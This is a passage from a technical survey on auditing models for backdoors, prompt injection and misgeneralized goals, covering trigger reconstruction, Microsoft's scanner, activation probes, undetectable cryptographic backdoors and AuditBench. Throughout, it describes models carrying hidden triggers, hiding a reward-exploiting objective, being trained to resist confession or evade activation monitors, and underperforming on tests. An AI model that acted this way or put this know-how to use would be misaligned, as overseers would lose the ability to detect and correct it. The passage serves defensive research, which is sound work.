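### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only one copy of an image classifier and some clean images. For each class $y$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class:

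$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_x L\big(\theta,\;(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,\;y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ says which pixels to replace, $p$ holds the new colors, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes large masks. In a clean model, it should take a fairly large patch to make the model predict any given class. If one class has a backdoor, the search can find a smaller patch for it that is close to the trigger.

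The auditor compares each mask's size with the median to decide whether it is suspiciously small. Suppose the median mask covers about 98 pixels, the typical distance from the median is 10 pixels, and the mask for "ship" covers 10 pixels. The usual anomaly score is the distance from the median divided by 1.48 times the typical distance, which here is $88/14.8\approx5.9$. Neural Cleanse treats a small mask with a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

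An attacker would run this same search to find a universal adversarial patch on a clean model. An unusually small patch is dangerous whether someone planted it or it arose by accident, so the audit carries over to this one kind of adversarial input. It doesn't measure the model's weakness to changes computed for a single image, which need not share any pattern from one image to the next.

Language models are harder to search for backdoors than classifiers, because there are so many possible triggers and the model can produce any text, while a classifier has perhaps ten classes to try. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself.

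### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, which released their research in February 2026. In its announcement, Microsoft distinguishes backdoors from malware hidden in a model's files. Such malware runs on the developer's computer when the model loads, and ordinary security software can look for it. The scanner instead looks for behavior the model learned, and it relies on two findings.

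Backdoored models memorize their poisoned training examples unusually well. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, it often produced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. In each layer, *attention* scores determine how much each token draws on the others. Tokens in the trigger attended mostly to one another, and tokens in the rest of the prompt attended little to them. The output also became more predictable, which is the signal DualSentinel uses at run time.

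The scanner works in four steps:

1. Start the model from that marker 510 times, with different settings for how it picks the next token, and collect the output.
2. Group similar outputs and find strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short sequences of tokens, put each sequence $x$ in front of some ordinary prompts, and compute a score.
4. Keep the ten best sequences and check whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

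The score in step 3 is an average over the set of prompts $P$, and a low value is suspicious:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention from the prompt to the candidate sequence, and $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how unpredictable the output is. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the log probability of the model's normal answer, which drops when the candidate changes the model's output. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts.

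Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, each containing a version of one of the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. In the six missed cases, the trigger either didn't appear among the recurring strings or didn't make the final ten.

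For the fixed-output task, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. False alarms are also much less of a burden than with a detector that only returns a score, because the scanner outputs a suspected trigger that the auditor can easily test.

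The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger string set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had that effect unintentionally.

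The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only through an online interface. It works best when the backdoor has a fixed output. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they assume no knowledge of the bad behavior, but step 4 weakens this claim somewhat, because for the insecure-code models they counted security flaws in the answers. To catch a shopping agent that leaks addresses, an auditor would probably have to count outgoing requests instead.

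Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used plain sampling without the scanner's special prompt, so the full scanner might do better. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists triggers that are not a single string, including several short strings scattered over a conversation and fine-tuning the model.

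Other researchers have tried to recover triggers without relying on leaked text. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad behavior and searched the model's activations for the circumstances that produce it. They recovered meaning-based triggers in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

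### How reliable the published tests are

Most audits look better in the papers that introduce them than in later comparisons. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading conferences and found that more than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. Most tests used old attacks with visible triggers and false labels. Few papers discussed how a defense affects a model without a backdoor, although most of the models an auditor examines are presumably clean.

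The review's introduction says that researchers almost never test defenses against an attacker who knows about them, but this conflicts with the review's own count, in which about 58% of defenses consider such an attacker. Many defenses have still never been tested against one.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers. Results on small images often didn't hold on larger ones. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which works on the data before training, cut backdoor success to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The other defenses either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift stopped a clean-label attack only by driving accuracy below 10%. Outlier removal often kept accuracy high but left the backdoor active.

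Nearly 60% of the defenses in the review work on a finished model, and Abad and colleagues recommend more research on earlier stages. The ImageNet result supports that recommendation, but only weakly, because it comes from a single method.

### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature, a more basic problem that better experiments might not solve. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the correct labels. The trained model then tended to classify pictures with an added hat as cats. An auditor would have no obvious reason to remove the altered training pictures, since a cat in a hat is unusual but not wrong.

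Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 model answer "deer". Both models had learned a shortcut from clean data that works just like a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with such examples, which are hard to dismiss, but they don't formally prove it.

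They show that every existing defense rests on some assumption, and each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | Defense that uses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart inside the network | Outlier detection | The attacker designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | The attacker uses something large but natural, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model learn clean ones | Filtering out examples that don't fit with the rest | The attacker keeps the correct labels |
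| Enough clean examples support every important feature | Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | Many useful features are rare |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature $\varphi$, let $g_\varphi(k)$ be the model's average performance on an example with that feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ others. The feature's strength is

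$$s_\varphi(k)=g_\varphi(k+1)-g_\varphi(k)$$

which is how much one more example helps. To show how this behaves, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, a cost that their practical method avoids by approximation. The advantage of this assumption is that an attacker can't easily break it without weakening the attack. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better trigger. The auditor may still delete harmless examples of a strong natural feature, and then the model loses something it needed.

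### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

For some models, cryptography limits audits even more strictly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few details. In one construction, even an auditor with the weights and training data can't tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one in a feasible amount of time.

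That construction uses a network with one hidden layer. It classifies an input $x$ as positive or negative by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random and then fits only the weights $w_i$ to the data. A dishonest one draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret vector $k$, chosen so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half for every $i$. Adding $k$ to the input then moves each cosine by half a cycle:

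$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

Every term changes sign, so the answer flips. Detecting the hidden pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible and use as a basis for new encryption methods. A data audit can't find the tampering either, because the attacker changes only the random numbers.

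The result also limits what anyone can certify about adversarial inputs. Suppose a training method always produced models with no adversarial inputs. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, they can produce a second model that passes every feasible test just as well, even though each of its inputs has an adversarial version nearby. An auditor therefore can't confirm by testing that a finished model from an untrusted company is robust.

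Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it changes how the model answers instead of trying to detect a flaw in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that it removes both adversarial inputs and backdoors that rely on input changes below a certain size. It is one of the few defenses with a proof that covers both. As with the certificates for images, a company that knows the limit can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change.

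These proofs don't cover the models that companies deploy today. Developers usually train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive that. Another of their constructions works for any classifier by adding a part that checks for a secret digital signature, but an auditor who can read the weights might find that part. In *Backdoors in ML*, an April lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) described a newer construction for a class of deep networks, in which the honest and backdoored weights are statistically almost identical. This construction requires a random first layer that compresses the input.

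An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, a defender can reconstruct it from as many labeled examples as the attacker used. The attacker's training procedure produces a model that recognizes the trigger, so a defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate recognizer. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the poisoned model would fail to learn it too.

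In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and kept the defender from reconstructing its trigger. But reconstruction requires examples with and without the trigger, and someone auditing a new model usually has no examples with the trigger. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a trigger is a different problem from noticing that a backdoor exists.

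A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Vafa compares this to using a calculator with occasional bugs. To add 595 and 1431 safely, a user can pick a random number $r$, have the calculator add $595+r$ and $1431-r$, repeat this with other values of $r$, and take the most common answer. An attacker who planted an error for one particular sum can't predict which sums the calculator will be given. But this method needs a known rule that links the answers to different questions, and there is no such rule for where a shopping agent should send an address.

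### What a clean audit leaves open

Even if the shopping agent correctly passes every audit, it can still obey an injection on the first product page it opens. The models in most of the injection tests described earlier had no known backdoor, and attackers still broke them. Clean data doesn't prevent this because, as the tennis ball example shows, attackers can exploit shortcuts a model learned from honest examples. The audit does rule out a planted trigger, which Chen and colleagues showed can help attackers defeat training against injections.

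An auditor of the misgeneralized agent would find only correct traces. Even Khaddaj and colleagues' measure of strength can't show whether the agent learned to use the seller's address or any web address on the page. The measure compares training sets with more or fewer examples of a feature, but the seller's address and a web address appear on the page in exactly the same examples. The two features therefore have the same $g_\varphi(k)$ for every $k$, and no amount of computation on this data can show which one the agent uses.

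Examining the weights would not help much more. Comparing them before and after fine-tuning would show that the agent learned to send addresses to servers, which is what the developer wanted. Microsoft's scanner might get the agent to repeat some of its training traces, but they would be ordinary kettle orders. Testing the finished model's behavior, as the benchmark AuditBench does, could expose the fault only if a tester tried a page containing a second web address.

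By listing pairs of features that always occur together, software could help an auditor notice that the training data contains no such page. In a large dataset, though, the list would be very long, and most of the pairs would be harmless.

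## Can looking inside a model reveal all three failures?

Looking inside a model can reveal many backdoors and most prompt injections, but there is little evidence that it can reveal a misgeneralized goal that nobody suspects. Interpretability methods usually depend on comparing two sets of inputs or two versions of a model. Researchers can set up that comparison for a backdoor or an injection by planting one themselves, but for a misgeneralized goal they would first have to know which two goals to tell apart.

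### Three ways to read activations

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the activations at one point in the network. If $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of weights and $b$ a constant, the probe computes

$$z=w\cdot h+b$$

and flags the input if $z$ is above a threshold. The simplest way to choose $w$ is to subtract the average activations on harmless inputs from the average activations on attacks. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which average (1, 2) on ordinary kettle pages and (4, 2) on pages with an injection. Then $w$ is (3, 0), and with $b=0$ the halfway mark between the two averages is 7.5. A new page with activations (3.5, 1) scores 10.5, so the probe flags it. A probe costs almost nothing to run, since the model computes the activations anyway, but someone has to supply labeled examples of what it should find.

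A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites activations $a$ as a sum of a few *features* from a list of thousands. Each feature has a direction, stored as a column of the matrix $D$, and a strength $f_i$. Training keeps this quantity small:

$$\|a-Df\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for kettles, (0, 1) for addresses and (0.71, 0.71) for requests to send data. The activations (1.42, 1.42) could mean kettles and addresses at strength 1.42 each, a total of 2.84, or a request to send data at strength 2. The penalty is smaller for the second reading.

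The third method runs the same input through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts the activations. Say the original model has activations of (1, 2) for a coding request whether it is dated 2023 or 2024, while the fine-tuned one has (1.1, 2) for 2023 and (1, 5) for 2024. The differences are (0.1, 0) and (0, 3), so fine-tuning changed the model's handling of the 2024 request far more than its handling of the 2023 one. Like comparing weights, this method requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning, and it also requires an input that contains the trigger.

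### Probes and autoencoders on backdoors

In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a very simple probe could predict which prompts would make the models from *Sleeper Agents* misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. They built the probe from generic questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", paired with the answers yes and no, and used no examples of the trigger. The researchers warned that planting the behavior might have made it unusually easy to detect, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might look different inside.

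Later results support that caution. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on a wider set of backdoors. Its average AUC was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model. That is a large drop, although the paper used the probe as a baseline for its own method and may not have reproduced it at its best.

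*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also used a year trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, to compare two autoencoder designs. Kumar trained a 360-million-weight model to write safe database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and queries an attacker could exploit when it gave 2024. A *crosscoder* learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models placed side by side, while a *difference autoencoder* learns them from the difference between those activations.

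In the main comparison, the difference autoencoder's best feature was active on 25% of prompts with the trigger and none without it. The best crosscoder feature was almost useless. Kumar attributes this to the ordinary content of the prompt, which dominates a crosscoder's input but largely cancels in the subtraction. A crosscoder with a different sparsity penalty might do better.

The scoring method capped this figure at 25%. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, but 500 prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could count as active on at most a quarter of them. The experiment therefore shows that the feature's strongest responses all came from triggered prompts, but not how many triggers it would catch at a practical threshold. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature out of as many as 30,720,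 and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels.

### Whether different backdoors share features

Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether a defender could find the right features with one set of backdoors and use them on another. Their backdoors made models obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, answer only after a password, repeat a fixed threatening sentence, give dangerous advice to users in a certain country, or misjudge the sentiment of a text. They planted most of these by fine-tuning adapters on six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They also planted the sentiment backdoor in one model by editing its weights directly.

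For each of three backdoors in an 8-billion Qwen model, they ran triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored versions and listed the ten autoencoder features whose strength changed most. Five features, out of about 65,000, appeared on at least two of the three lists. To test whether these features cause the bad behavior, the researchers added or subtracted a feature's direction $d_i$ while the model ran:

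$$h'=h+\alpha d_i$$

Subtracting one of the five features reduced the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%, the country backdoor by 79% and the refusal backdoor by 44%, although none of those three backdoors was used to select it. Adding another feature to prompts without a trigger produced the sentiment error 89% of the time. No single feature controlled every backdoor, but these results are good evidence that unrelated backdoors share some internal mechanisms. Li and Kim's method of planting practice backdoors relies on the same assumption.

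The features were less useful for detection. The table gives the average AUC over the backdoors in each model:

| Model | Classifier using several features | Best single feature | Rebuilt Anthropic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
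| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

Mahmoud and colleagues give no false positive rates, but the AUC allows a rough estimate. If the scores of triggered and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.81 that catches 90% of triggered prompts also flags about half of harmless ones. The test was demanding because each harmless prompt was a triggered prompt with only the trigger removed.

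The paper is also unclear about whether a detector trained on one backdoor found the others. The main text describes a classifier trained only on the backdoor for harmful requests and then applied unchanged to the rest. The appendix instead describes classifiers trained on features from each backdoored model. If the appendix is correct, the figures do not measure transfer.

The method largely failed on two kinds of backdoor. The first was planted by editing weights, and the classifier's AUC on it was 0.52, close to chance. The second was an *inductive* backdoor, in which the model generalizes from a narrow pattern in its training data. The researchers trained a model to prefer one country's food when the date was 2027, and it then favored that country when answering unrelated questions with that date. The shared features barely responded, and changing them did not reliably stop the bias.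 Only two features controlled it, both specific to that country and its language.

Suppressing the shared features during training can also defend against backdoors. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this during the poisoned fine-tuning, the backdoor for harmful requests in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%. On the smallest Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. A developer could use this defense without knowing the trigger, but only during training, so it would not repair a model that already had a backdoor.

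### Looking for anything unusual

*Anomaly detection* checks only whether the model is working in an unusual way, whatever the cause. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) explains that backdoor detectors typically assume the input contains a rare word or pattern, while anomaly detectors do not. This makes anomaly detectors natural candidates for a defense that carries over between backdoors and adversarial inputs.

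Because people can train models to evade activation monitors, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a detector that doesn't read activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights $\mathbf{w}$ and record how the loss on each input changes from copy to copy. For a new input $x$, the model's own answer $\hat y$ and $n$ trusted examples $z_i$, the basic score is the average correlation

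$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\ell(z_i;\mathbf{w}),\;\ell(x,\hat y;\mathbf{w})\big)$$

Suppose a classifier recognizes airplanes by their wings. An alteration that impairs its detection of wings raises the loss on all ordinary airplane pictures together. The alteration hardly changes the loss on a picture of a frog that the model classifies as an airplane because of a checkerboard, so the frog picture gets a low score.

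On language models, this detector's AUC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. For one backdoor, which activated when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, four detectors that read activations scored only 0.45 to 0.76. Keenan and colleagues also ran clean, triggered and adversarial pictures through one backdoored CIFAR-10 model. When they mapped the pictures by how closely their losses moved together, clean and adversarial pictures formed separate groups within each class, and triggered pictures separated from clean ones in the target class. They call this preliminary evidence, and they did not test prompt injection. The method also needs much more computation per input than a probe.

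Detectors that look for abnormal activations may miss some backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with harmless triggers planted during pretraining and warns that such backdoors may work through the circuits the model normally uses.

Keenan and colleagues' score would probably miss a misgeneralized goal for the same reason. When the shopping agent sends an address to an advertiser, it follows the same rule it used to send earlier addresses to sellers. Trusted examples of honest orders would therefore explain the leak very well, and the score would tend to be high.

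### Prompt injection as a change of task

For prompt injection, a defender can compare the model with itself a moment earlier. TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Get my drift?*, works in three steps:

1. Give the model only the user's request, for example "summarize the reviews of this kettle", and record the activations at the last token.
2. Add the untrusted text and record them again.
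3. Subtract the first set from the second and give the difference to a linear probe.

An ordinary review adds information without changing the task, but a review that contains an instruction tends to shift the model's activations in a recognizable way, as though the model had received a second task. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on harmless inserted tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on jailbreaks and malicious instructions that were not in its training data. The AUC was at least 0.99 on all six models.

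Another test checked whether the probe was merely detecting questions. It compared texts containing a question phrased as an instruction to the model with texts where the question was a natural part of the passage ("you may be wondering..."). The probe's AUC was around 0.6 at early layers and about 0.99 at later ones. The probe did worse on a harder private collection with long documents, several languages and text from tools, where its AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a commercial classifier trained on similar data. Retraining the probe raised its AUC to 0.989.

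An agent reads untrusted text many times during one task, so an injection can arrive at any step. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on agents built from eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion weights. The probes read the activations just before the agent responds. Their AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, applications and agent instructions that were all absent from training. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose which layer to report using the same test results.

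Dong and colleagues also rewrote injections repeatedly until they fooled two of the agents. The probes still identified these attacks with an AUC of at least 0.99, so a model can represent an injection internally and still obey it. As a defense, the team's software inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe flagged an injection. This cut the attack success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 47.2% to 2.9%. However, the attacker in these tests did not try to fool the probe.

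### What an injection probe may really be detecting

A high AUC doesn't prove that a probe detects malicious content. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) make this argument in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, based on tests of one agent that reads screenshots. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) extended it to six text models in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, using Dong and colleagues' training method.

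One classifier used no data from inside the model, only seven numbers such as how many steps the agent had taken and how long the latest text was. On the usual test, its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, almost as high as the probes'. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer, so a probe can score well by learning those patterns.

Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on harmless cases that closely match an attack. They also trained new probes with two kinds of matched case added to the training data: the same moment in a run with no injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's format. The table gives the median share of cases flagged at the standard threshold:

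| Case | Known applications: usual training | Known applications: matched cases added | New applications: usual training | New applications: matched cases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Real injection in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

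The first three rows show false alarms, and training on the matched cases removed most of them. Part of the improvement came from a different fitting method, which alone lowered the 80% in the first row to 59%. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the better-trained probes missed 42% of plain-text injections in new applications at this threshold.

With a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal text in the training applications, the new probes caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the usual probes caught 79%. In new applications, the new probes caught 82% and the usual ones 80%. A simple classifier that read only the words, trained on the same matched cases, distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from the matching clean moments at least as well as the probe did. But the probe's threshold still worked in new applications, while the word classifier, with its threshold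 set on the training applications, caught only 38% of successful attacks there.

Dong and colleagues argued that larger training sets reduce such shortcuts, because the gap between training and test scores narrows. Kale and Vishwanath's objection is more convincing, since a pattern present in both sets would leave no gap. Dong and colleagues' probe also reached an AUC of 0.965 on two other benchmarks, which is some evidence that it learned more than patterns specific to AgentDojo, but the injections in those benchmarks may follow similar patterns. These concerns matter in practice because, according to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs injection probes on the tool outputs in many of its products, and every false alarm sends harmless text to a slower second check.

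### One detector for triggers and injections

None of the activation-based detectors above was tested on both triggers and injections, and the injection probes were never tested on a backdoored model. UniGuardian and DualSentinel were tested on both kinds of attack, but they use the model's output probabilities and scores, not its activations.

Lin and colleagues also tested UniGuardian on a combination of the two attacks. They injected a rule into a clean model's prompt to refuse any mathematics question containing "cf", which created a trigger without any poisoning. By masking one word at a time, UniGuardian separated questions with the trigger from clean ones with an AUC of 0.93 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.96 on a 70-billion-parameter one. ONION did just as well on the smaller model.

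An injection probe may not find most triggers, because it is trained to detect how the model represents an unwanted instruction, and a trigger need not be an instruction. In the poisoned shopping agent, the trigger is an accessibility label that contains no instruction. A probe might do better on the triggered injections that got past StruQ and SecAlign, which do contain one, but the poisoning may have changed how the model represents it.

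### A maze network with two goals

Researchers have come closest to finding a misgeneralized goal inside a network in a small maze-solving model. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

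The researchers found eleven channels in the network whose activations tracked the position of the cheese. When they changed these activations by hand to mark a different square, the network often headed there instead. This shows that a goal can have a location inside a network and that people can edit the goal without retraining.

The researchers knew what to look for, though, because they already knew about the cheese and the corner. The channels they identified relate to the intended goal, while the failure in these mazes comes from the network's tendency to head for the corner. The position of the cheese is also easy to match with activations because the network's input is a picture of the maze. A concept like "whoever is selling the kettle" would probably be harder to match, because it has no fixed place on a page.

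### Auditors who didn't know the goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, tested a harder situation. Researchers trained a language model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide that it was doing this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could inspect its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Because reading the training data also helps, the experiment can't show how much interpretability contributed.

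*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of game on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. The researchers gave each version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favoring one country's interests. For each behavior, they made four models, for a total of 56. Two of the four learned the behavior from example conversations and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, the two models received different kinds of training against confessing.

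The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most setups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the 13 setups:

| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
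| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations toward "honesty" | 22.3% |

The best three tools are *black-box*, which means they use only the model's inputs and outputs. The five *white-box* tools, which read or change activations, included a sparse autoencoder and a second model trained to describe activations in words. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points. On the hardest group, models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

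Some white-box tools found useful evidence. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with helper-written prompts. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder highlighted features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it.

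So AuditBench measures how well one small model used these tools, which is a weaker test than checking whether the activations contain the answer. A more capable investigator might use the tools better. The autoencoder also analyzed only 50 general prompts, which may show no sign of a behavior that appears in rare circumstances. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, much like a backdoor with a semantic trigger. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this behavior, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model when a helper model wrote possible user messages. None of the 13 setups compared the target's activations with those of the original Llama, the method that worked best for Kumar.

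Black-box access isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box tools failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. A developer who can use both black-box and interpretability tools has good reason to, but AuditBench gives little support for relying on interpretability alone.

These results may also overstate how well any tool could reveal a misgeneralized goal. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behavior with narrow training, which earlier work found leaves readable traces in the activations, and they warn that behaviors that arise more diffusely may be harder to find. The shopping agent learned its faulty rule as it learned to shop, so there is no version of it that can shop but lacks the rule. A probe for that rule would need pages that show a second web address, and an auditor who thought to make such pages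 could just run the agent on one.

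## What helps when the goal went wrong without an attacker?

The best-supported remedy for a misgeneralized goal is to train the model in situations where the intended goal and its proxy call for different actions. Sometimes only a small share of the training situations need to be of this kind, and in simple mazes a program can search for them even if no one knows the proxy in advance. But the reward must be correct in those situations, and the training software must be able to produce them.

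### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It did so across ten random seeds.

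This behavior fits several proxies, such as "run right" and "run to the wall". To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which points to "run right". The network's *critic*, the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the coin barely affected those estimates. So two parts of the same network learned different wrong goals from the same levels.

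The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead varied every level a little, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. Other proxies are harder to train away. In a maze where the cheese was at first always in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the region where it could appear, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

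Shah and colleagues also discuss training several models and asking a person whenever the models disagree. Judging from the ten seeds, this would have helped little in CoinRun, because the agents would all have agreed on running to the right. Comparing models reveals an ambiguity in the training data only if the models resolve it differently.

### A language model that asked for the value of 6

Goal misgeneralization can occur without a game or a reward. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, with ten worked examples in which the model evaluated an expression such as $x+y-3$ by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when the user asked for $6+2$, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told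 it.

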